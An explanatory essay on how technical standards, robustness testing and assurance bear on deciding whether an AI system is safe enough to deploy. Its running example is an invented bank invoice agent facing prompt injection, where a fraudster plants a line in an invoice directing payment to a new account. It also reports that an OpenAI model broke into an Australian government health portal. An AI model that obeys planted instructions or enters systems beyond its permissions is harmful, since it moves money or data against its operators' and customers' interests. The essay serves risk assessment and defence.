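# Standards, robustness and assurance as evidence that an AI system is safe enough to deploy

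## What it means to call an AI system safe enough to deploy

An AI system is deployed when it goes into operational use and people outside the team that built it start to depend on it. No system is free of risk, so whoever decides whether to deploy it must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Three kinds of work inform that decision. Technical standards set out what the system must do, robustness engineering keeps it working under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, and assurance produces and checks the evidence. Whether the three together justify deployment depends first on what "safe enough" means, and the phrase is imprecise.

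Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a language model connected to software through which it can act, to handle incoming invoices. The agent reads 1,000,000 invoices a year and can start payments. Of those invoices, 1,000 contain hostile instructions that a fraudster has planted for the model to read, such as a line directing the money to a new account, which security researchers call prompt injection. The bank tolerates one unauthorised payment a year, so its tolerated failure rate is 1 in 1,000 hostile invoices. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

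The rate applies only to hostile invoices. An agent that paid out on every one of them would still handle 99.9% of its post correctly, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The rate is also an average. If each hostile invoice had a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the bank would see no unauthorised payments in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. A board that wants never more than one in any year needs a stricter requirement.

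### Hazard, risk and what is left over

The core definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, written by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm includes injury to people and damage to property. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. At the bank, the hazard is an agent that reads strangers' text and can move money. Exposure is the 1,000 hostile invoices, and the event is the agent acting on one of them. A clerk who spots the payment and recalls it in time lowers the probability of loss, even though the agent has failed.

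The bank's tolerance is cruder than this because it counts a payment for printer paper the same as a payment for an office building. ISO/IEC want drafters to state acceptable levels of severity as well as probability, and a real bank would probably add a limit on the sum.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and a decision to deploy has to weigh it. ISO/IEC rank the ways of reducing it: safer design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. This is because a design property tends to stay effective, whereas even good guards fail and people ignore instructions. The bank could build the agent so that it can pay only accounts on an approved list. If that proved unworkable, the bank could add a separate check before each payment. Telling staff to watch for odd invoices would be a poor substitute for either.

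The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe system may therefore still cause harm occasionally. Because the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, the guide advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The *safety* (2023) entry in Electropedia, the electrotechnical commission's online vocabulary, adds that the intolerable level of risk needs to be defined case by case.

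It matters who decides how much risk is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes risk tolerance as the level of risk that an individual or organisation is willing to take on. The bank's one payment a year fits that description, but it may not fit the ISO/IEC guide, which refers to society's values. If the money comes out of a customer's account, the bank has decided how often somebody else may lose money to fraud, and the customer or the bank's supervisor might well choose a lower figure.

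The estimate of 1,000 hostile invoices depends on a threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, what they want, and what they know and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The bank's threat model might describe an outsider who poses as a supplier and wants money sent to an account he controls. He can put any text he likes into an invoice, cannot touch the bank's software, and knows roughly what sort of model the bank uses. The 1-in-1,000 rate therefore does not cover a dishonest employee who can edit the agent's instructions, or anyone who tampered with the model's training data. NIST's security glossary classes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment, so leaving a threat out of the model leaves that risk unassessed.

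### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from any cause, and security concerns harm caused by an adversary, though usage varies a good deal. Bengio and colleagues count harm from both misuse and malfunction under safety, and reserve security for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, restrict safety to unintended harm, so the boundary with security is intent. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, proposes separate Chinese words for the two ideas and borrows a distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. The broad sense of safety, which covers harm from any cause, is best for deciding whether to deploy a system, because a customer whose money goes to the wrong account is harmed whether the cause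 was a smudged digit or a fraudster.

The narrower word is still useful, because a good record with accidents is poor evidence about attacks. Lin and colleagues explain why with an analogy from communications. A sender attaches a checksum to a message, a short number computed from its contents, and the receiver computes the number again. If noise on the line has changed the message, the two numbers will normally differ. But a forger can easily alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Stopping him requires a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. Similarly, the bank could run its agent over old invoices for months, find hardly any errors, and still have learned almost nothing about how the agent would handle an invoice written to deceive it.

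Attacks also make it doubtful that failures are independent of one another, as the 37% and 26% above assume. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, with software, whose failures are systematic, meaning they have a cause in the design and recur whenever the cause does. A fraudster whose wording works on the agent once will presumably send it again, so real years would more likely be either clean or very bad.

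An agent needs both security and safety protections because it takes in text that outsiders control and then acts on the world. Prompt injection is a security breach, and the lost money is the resulting safety harm. Zhao gives a parallel case from driving. A manufacturer argues that its automated car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario it has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security flaw invalidates the safety argument, and a reviewer who asked only about road hazards would have missed it.

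The bank would also need to guard against the agent's own mistakes, since it might pay the same invoice twice without any attacker being involved. Khlaaf argues that threat modelling, which exists to protect a system from its environment, is poorly suited to finding harms that the system itself causes, and that it belongs inside a wider safety assessment. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) likewise calls for explicit safety and security objectives, however people define the two terms. The bank's tolerance of one payment a year covers only fraud, so honest mistakes would need a separate limit.

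### Safe enough for what, and where

A claim that a system is safe enough must specify the system, the use, the setting and the tolerated level of risk. For the bank, the claim might be that an agent with a specific model and specific payment permissions is safe enough to pay supplier invoices at a bank that receives about 1,000 hostile invoices a year and tolerates one unauthorised payment.

If the agent fails on exactly 1 hostile invoice in 1,000, it meets the tolerance here. A larger bank that receives 10,000 hostile invoices a year should expect ten unauthorised payments a year from the same agent. If that bank also tolerates only one, it needs a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A charity that uses the same model to sort invoices into folders, with no power to pay, could tolerate a far higher failure rate, because each failure would waste only a few minutes of someone's time.

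Khlaaf argues that an AI system's safety depends on how and where it is used. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that AI developers assess risk separately for each intended use and borrow the operational design domain from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. In her view, most audits of algorithms examine a model's general properties without such a description, which makes it impossible to assess the risk of a general-purpose model because it has too many applications to consider.

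This is sound advice for the bank, and it leaves much of the work to the bank. A model's developer can report how often the model follows hostile instructions in tests, but the bank has to find out how many such instructions arrive in its own post and decide what the agent may do with money. The advice is harder to follow for a company that releases a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, to the public. That is also a deployment, but people can use the model for almost anything, almost anywhere. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use such an open-ended system. A claim that such a release is safe has to be either very general or limited to a few named harms.

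### What must hold, whether it holds, and how others can know

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements, test methods or guidance for repeated use. Kinds of standard differ in how fully they specify what must hold. According to ISO/IEC, the committee that drafts a standard may assess the risk itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave the assessment to whoever uses the document. If the committee assessed the risk, the standard could specify which safeguards the bank's invoice agent must have. If it left the assessment to users, the bank would have to identify its own hazards, and the tolerance of one payment a year would remain its own choice.

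Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps a stated property when its inputs or surroundings change within a stated range. The bank's required property is that no payment leaves without authorisation, and the range includes the hostile invoices, odd layouts, bad scans and languages the agent seldom meets. Bengio and colleagues define robustness more loosely, as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but engineers cannot test a range until it is specified. The bank also cannot determine how robust the agent is from its design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine learning lacks the safety guarantees that engineers can give for many aircraft and cars. Khlaaf attributes this to the fact that a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The bank's engineers must therefore attack the agent and count how often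 it makes an unauthorised payment.

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that gives others justified confidence in a claim about a system. The bank's engineers may know their agent well, but its directors, customers and supervisor do not, so they have to rely on evidence they can examine, such as a safety case (a structured argument from evidence), an audit or a certificate. They can misunderstand the terms used in that evidence. Khlaaf observes that a red team in cybersecurity stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A director who reads that the agent has been through "red teaming" may therefore imagine a much more demanding test than the one that took place.

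### From specification to standard

The division into specification, robustness and assurance comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small simulated environments for testing learning agents and sorted the problems in them into robustness and specification. Ortega, Maini and colleagues added assurance in *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018). DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited their work on specification problems, and CSET later used the same three categories to introduce the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead divides the development of trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification.

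The meaning of "assurance" has changed. Ortega, Maini and colleagues used it to mean monitoring and controlling a system in operation, while CSET uses it to mean that human operators can analyse and understand the system. Evidence that persuades an outsider is different from both, although an operator's understanding can contribute to it.

The step from specification to standard is larger. A specification states what one system should do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, it is a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. The bank can write its own specification in an afternoon and change it the next day. A standard needs agreement among many parties and covers many systems. Even a guide such as *Safety aspects* requires the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and the broadest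 safety standards apply to a wide range of products. (The vocabulary overlaps awkwardly here, since ISO/IEC also publish documents called "technical specifications", which belong on the standards side of the line.)

A specification can be exact and still omit the harm that matters. Khlaaf gives two requirements for an automated car. It must get into the correct lane before a turn, and it must never cross a lane boundary if doing so would force a road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement perfectly while driving others off the road. Similarly, an agent specified to pay every invoice as the invoice directs would meet its specification even when it sent money to a fraudster. A standard written by people who have seen many such systems may catch that omission, but it is unlikely to contain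 the figure of 1 in 1,000, because that figure comes from one bank's post and tolerance.

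## Technical standards and what conformity with them shows

A product, process or organisation conforms to a standard when it fulfils the standard's requirements. How much conformity shows depends on those requirements, which vary widely. Some cover how a company makes decisions about AI and others cover the system it builds, so a company can conform to a respected standard and still sell a dangerous product.

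*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A supplier could therefore ignore every "should" in a standard and still conform to it. Drafters also label each clause as normative, meaning it counts towards conformity, or informative, meaning it does not.

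### Four kinds of standard and one invoice agent

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its affairs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and get management to approve the remaining risk. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The bank would therefore have to write down its tolerance of one unauthorised payment a year, judge the threat of prompt injection against it, and have a manager accept the remaining risk. It would probably also have to document how it tests the agent, but it would choose both the tolerance and the test.

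Standards that set security requirements deal with the AI system itself. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, groups the requirements of its EN 304 223 under 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old data and models. The standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and to assess the risk of granting them. An invoice agent has to start payments, but it probably doesn't need to add payees or change a supplier's account number. If the bank removed those permissions, the agent could not act on the fraudster's planted line about a new account. This makes conformity much more relevant to the bank's decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe, because a bank that wanted its agent to pay new suppliers on first contact could keep the permission to add payees,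 record the risk and still conform.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and for electrotechnical subjects, are preparing more detailed requirements. *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, draft of May 2026) covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its term for what the fraudster does with his invoices is indirect prompt injection. Under the draft, a provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then selects and tests measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. One clause deals with what testers assume an attacker knows. The bank's testers, for example, would have to state whether their imaginary fraudster has seen the agent's instructions, because an agent that resists an attacker who hasn't read them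 may fail against one who has.

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The table of contents suggests that these criteria leave much unspecified. The clause on acceptance criteria for tests takes up less than a page, and only about one of the twelve pages on protective measures covers threats to generative models. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a conforming agent could still run on an unpatched payment server.

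A test-method standard sets out how to measure a property. The ISO/IEC 24029 series does this for the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical, and describes a workflow that begins with stating the robustness goal. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically. Before anyone tested the invoice agent this way, the bank would have to write down the property it requires and the range of invoices over which that property should hold. Conformity shows only that the test followed the standard's method, so a laboratory could conform and still report that the agent obeys one hostile invoice in five.

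The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. Under "manage", it determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether deployment should proceed. The bank would end up with a useful written decision about its agent, but NIST expressly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. The framework also has no mandatory "shall" clauses, so a buyer can hardly check a supplier's claim to be "aligned with" it.

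### Two certificates and one unsafe agent

Suppose the bank decides to buy an agent instead of building one. Two invented suppliers, Alder and Birch, each hold a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001.

Alder's risk criterion is that its agent may obey at most 1 hostile invoice in 1,000. Its engineers attacked the agent, found that it failed too often, restricted it to approved accounts, and retested it until it met the criterion. Birch's criterion is that its agent must handle at least 99.9% of all invoices correctly. Birch considered prompt injection in its risk assessment but rated the risk as low, noting that only 1 invoice in 1,000 is hostile. Its agent obeys 1 hostile invoice in 20. At the bank, that would mean 50 unauthorised payments a year, fifty times what the bank tolerates. Yet 50 errors in 1,000,000 invoices is a success rate of 99.995%, so Birch still meets its own criterion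 if its agent makes few other mistakes.

An auditor visits both companies and finds that each has set criteria, assessed and treated its risks, obtained management's approval for the residual risk, and audited itself. The certificates correctly state that both companies' management systems conform to the standard. Neither certificate shows whether the agent would be safe enough in the bank's post room, which is what the bank wanted to know.

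ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess the consequences an AI system may have for individuals, groups and society, including the bank's customers. If a company never considered prompt injection, an auditor could point to a gap in the assessment. It is harder to argue that a competent auditor would have stopped Birch, which considered the threat and judged it small. An auditor who insisted on a stricter figure would be substituting a personal view of tolerable risk for the company's, with no figure in the standard to support it.

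The certificate is still some evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of suppliers with safe agents could get one, as could 60% of suppliers with unsafe agents. If a bank initially thought a supplier's agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the certificate should raise its estimate that the agent is safe from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Any certificate is stronger evidence when it is much harder for unsafe suppliers to get than for safe ones. Requirements on the agent itself, such as limited permissions, presumably make a certificate harder for unsafe suppliers to get than requirements on meetings and records do.

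The records are still useful. Because Birch has a management system, it must have written down its risk criteria, its assessment and its management's approval, whereas an uncertified supplier might have no such records. If the bank asks Birch for its records, it will find the 99.9% criterion and can work out within minutes why it is the wrong measure.

### How a European standard acquires legal effect

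So far, conformity has been a matter between buyer and seller. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, it can also have legal consequences. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article gives no figure for "appropriate", and the Act leaves "robustness" vague too. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission and Bisconti and Galisai describe the route in much the same way:

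1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a request that identifies the legal provisions in need of support. Its request for the AI Act covers ten areas, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate items.
2. JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC established in 2021, drafts the text with experts who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers but do not write.
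3. The drafters add an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support. Independent consultants, whom the Commission appoints, scrutinise the mapping.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry, where national members and other interested parties comment on it, and then normally to a formal vote of the national bodies.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission reviews it against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
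6. Providers who follow the cited standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that it covers.

Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, the drafters can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers this where the text fits the law. But in the Commission's view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. Birch's case suggests why a regulator would want one. A company that can choose its own risk criteria may choose them to suit its business, whereas the Act exists to protect other people.

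Under the presumption of conformity, the authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity when a provider follows a cited standard. Otherwise the provider has to defend its own method to them line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai put it. The authorities can still disprove conformity, and the presumption extends only as far as the mapping in the annex. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation. Even a precise mapping shows only that the standard matches the law, and a system could satisfy both yet fail in a way that the drafters of neither foresaw.

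The invoice agent would probably never benefit from the presumption under Article 15, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but not ones that pay suppliers. The bank could still follow prEN 18282 voluntarily, since the draft allows for use outside the high-risk category, but the value of conformity as evidence would then depend entirely on the tests behind it.

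### Late drafts and a faster procedure

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, but they were not ready by then. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 lists August 2025 as the due date for submission to public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC submitted it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

By then the two organisations had already changed their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would receive them for information and final comments.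 If the public enquiry on a draft was favourable, there would be no formal vote.

The objection is that this weakens consensus, which gives a standard much of its authority. A few people finish the text, and the working groups have less power to change it. CEN and CENELEC answer that the drafting group only consolidates material, that the public enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the measures are temporary. This is a fair answer about access, since anyone who could comment before still can, but it is less convincing about the effect of the comments. When the organisations skip the formal vote, they will deal with enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body pointed out that a draft's tests did not cover instructions hidden in the image of a scanned invoice. The first edition could be published with that gap and, if the Commission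 cited it, providers would have the presumption of conformity until a second edition came out. The Commission's own review might catch the problem, although its purpose is to check the text against the law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Without the change, the duties for listed uses would have begun in August 2026, three months after prEN 18282 went out for comment.

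The same catalogue entry, which dates from mid-2026, lists 12 January 2027 as the draft's publication date. On that schedule, prEN 18282 is still a draft in December 2026 and will narrowly miss the target of publication in the last quarter of 2026. Its cover page carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard, so nobody can yet claim a presumption of conformity from following it. Publication in January would leave less than eleven months for the Commission's review, the citation and the providers' own engineering before the first high-risk duties begin.

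### Whether AI can be standardised at all

Some of the delay may come from the difficulty of standardising AI. Standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI doesn't fit this assumption. Many AI systems are stochastic, so the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing the random seed and the hardware, but then the test no longer resembles normal operation. If two laboratories each sent the bank's agent the same 1,000 hostile invoices, one might count one unauthorised payment and the other three, without either having made a mistake.

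The tests are also immature. Benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Harm from language models can depend on how prompts and tools interact, so a single score is weak evidence of safety, and a useful assessment needs families of tests and attacks. A standard has to define these precisely enough for different laboratories to get similar results, but broadly enough to cover new attacks. An evaluation done at launch also goes out of date as providers update their models and the data around them drifts, and repeating all of it after every update could cost too much.

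Bisconti and Galisai accept all these difficulties and still think that standards are workable. To deal with randomness, they propose redefining reproducibility so that laboratories look for measured properties that stay stable under controlled variation, rather than identical outputs. A standard could require a baseline measurement with fixed seeds and software versions, followed by measurements under changes that imitate real operation. Laboratories would report confidence intervals and the variance between runs. Under this rule, the laboratory that counted one payment and the laboratory that counted three might well agree about the agent.

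To handle rapid change, they propose that a standard distinguish what a provider monitors continuously, what it tests periodically, and what requires a formal reassessment. The provider would decide in advance which changes trigger a reassessment. The bank might monitor payments daily, run test attacks on the agent every quarter, and repeat the full assessment whenever the supplier replaced the underlying model. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require a staged release. The agent might begin with invoices below €500 and move on to larger ones only if monitoring showed no problems.

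Bisconti and Galisai's main reply is that a general standard cannot set thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore propose two layers. General standards, which they call horizontal, fix the processes, the families of tests and the form of the evidence. Sector profiles add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds for a particular use. For example, a profile for clinical decision support might take a general robustness test and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system detects), while a rail profile might use the same test with quite different limits.

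A banking profile would have caught Birch if it had set a maximum failure rate on hostile invoices, which is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001. But a single rate may not suit every bank in the sector, since a bank that receives more hostile invoices needs a lower rate to stay within the same yearly limit. A profile could avoid this by limiting the expected number of hostile invoices paid per year, or the money lost, but each bank would then have to estimate how many attacks it receives. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the sector's authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is responsible for a given control.

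Their scheme works best where a sector already has a regulator, a body of experience and some agreement about tolerable harm. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector. The model's provider can follow the general layer and report the results, but there may be no profile that defines which results are good enough.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, calls for technical standards that provide "measurable security baselines". It also calls for common terminology and for rigorous specifications for top-tier red-teaming, calibrated to the adversary. These make a reasonable set of criteria for a security standard: a third party can measure the result, the test matches the attacker the system will face, and readers understand the terms in the same way. Birch's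 99.9% meets the first criterion, but that is not enough, because the figure is calibrated to the average invoice. Gekker and colleagues add that a fix has to reach the people who need it, since cost and a lack of skilled staff can delay adoption even when the technology exists.

The participants ranked red-teaming specifications second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, and they ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Technical standards themselves were not among the ten areas ranked most important. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and auditing services, and the paper discloses that Irregular may benefit financially if others adopt its recommendations. For this reason, RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, put the paper through independent peer review. The criteria seem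 sound regardless of who profits from them, but there is more reason to be cautious about the rankings.

### Who is writing standards for frontier models

The harmonised standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter commits to writing a safety and security framework, defining in advance which levels of systemic risk it will accept, and proceeding with a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code leaves much of the threshold to the company, although the signatory must also report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission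 points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to show compliance, but the burden of proof does not shift.

In the United States, the largest developers plan to write standards themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with other leading companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would proceed without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which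 US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

According to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would share that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Stan, they had also not set out any enforcement powers.

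Critics quoted in the Chinese account fear that the authority will favour incumbents. It would decide which models count as "frontier" and what their developers must do, so the three founding companies could end up setting the conditions for entering their own market. Developers of open-source models worry most, because they might have to meet standards they had little part in writing. However, the first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, so the early burden would fall mainly on the founders. That relief could be temporary, since other developers would come under the standards once their models reached a capability threshold set by the authority.

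Other critics think that self-regulation would be too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates thinks it is not enough for AI. Both complaints could be right, because a test that the founders already pass would demand little of them but might still be expensive for a small rival. How the authority chooses its members and its threshold would therefore matter a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July 2026, when federal involvement still looked likely, that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body worked. The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but apparently had not done so as of early December.

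Separately, after a meeting on 3 December with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, the White House stated that the companies had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement. The companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Standards of this kind are company rules, so unless the six companies agree on a common text, an auditor who finds that they all conform will have checked each one against a different document.

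The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration from November 2026, commits its signatories to develop and follow common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

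Australia intends to use legislation. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November the government announced that it would put mandatory protections into law under the name "Australian AI Standards". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six proposed obligations. Frontier AI companies would have to:

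- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes.

Despite the name, these would be legal duties, which a new regulator would enforce with "significant penalties". They are still very general. Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident, or to say what "rapidly" means. Until it does, a company could not tell whether it conformed. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society has asked how anyone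 will know that the assessors are competent.

Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that the government was still writing the bills that would create the regulator when it announced the plan. A parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), dated 2 December, highlights a proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, and a suggestion that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The recommendations do not change current law, and any reform must still go through the legislative process.

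## Robustness against attack and unfamiliar inputs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a bank would want the same of its invoice agent. Before testing for robustness, engineers must choose which property the system has to keep, the range of changed inputs over which it has to keep that property (the perturbation set), and whether to judge the system by its average or worst result over that range. Two engineers who choose differently can test the same agent and correctly reach opposite verdicts.

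The bank wants no unauthorised payments, whether inputs change by accident, as with a poor scan, or deliberately, as with a fraudster's instructions. Researchers call the ability to cope with accidental changes natural robustness and the ability to cope with deliberate ones adversarial robustness.

### Average case and worst case

The average-case failure rate of a system is

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q(x)}\big[\ell(f, x')\big]$$

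and its worst-case failure rate is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f, x')\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the system and $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a genuine invoice. $D$ describes which ordinary inputs arrive and how often. $S(x)$ is the perturbation set for $x$, meaning every changed version of that invoice that the claim covers, and $x'$ is one of those versions. $Q(x)$ gives the probability of each version. The loss $\ell(f, x')$ is 1 if the system breaks the required property on $x'$ and 0 if it keeps it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average, over ordinary inputs where its subscript is $x \sim D$ and over changed versions where its subscript is $x' \sim Q(x)$. The term $\max$ picks the largest loss in the set, so a single bad version is enough to make it 1. (If a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, $\ell$ becomes the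 probability of failure.)

Suppose every invoice has 1,000 changed versions, all equally likely, and the agent makes an unauthorised payment on exactly one of them. Its average-case failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the most the bank tolerates, but its worst-case failure rate is 100% because every invoice has a version that causes a failure. The bank should expect one unauthorised payment from the year's 1,000 hostile invoices if the fraudsters pick versions at random, and 1,000 if they know which version works.

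The average is usually the right measure for blurred scans, because nobody chooses the blur to do the most damage. Fraudsters look for inputs that work, so $Q$ shifts towards those inputs, and an average that the bank measured last year may be far too low this year. The worst case is a safer measure but harder to determine. Nobody can try every text that a fraudster might write, so a test reveals only the worst input the testers found. Mathematical proofs can sometimes establish the true maximum, though for perturbation sets much narrower than the possible wordings of an invoice.

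### A requirement that nobody can test

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standards meant to specify the AI Act's robustness requirement are hardly more definite than the Act itself. According to the paper, the technical report on neural networks in the ISO/IEC 24029 series defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Some input will defeat any system, so none can meet this definition if it is taken literally, but all of them can if the supplier may choose the circumstances.

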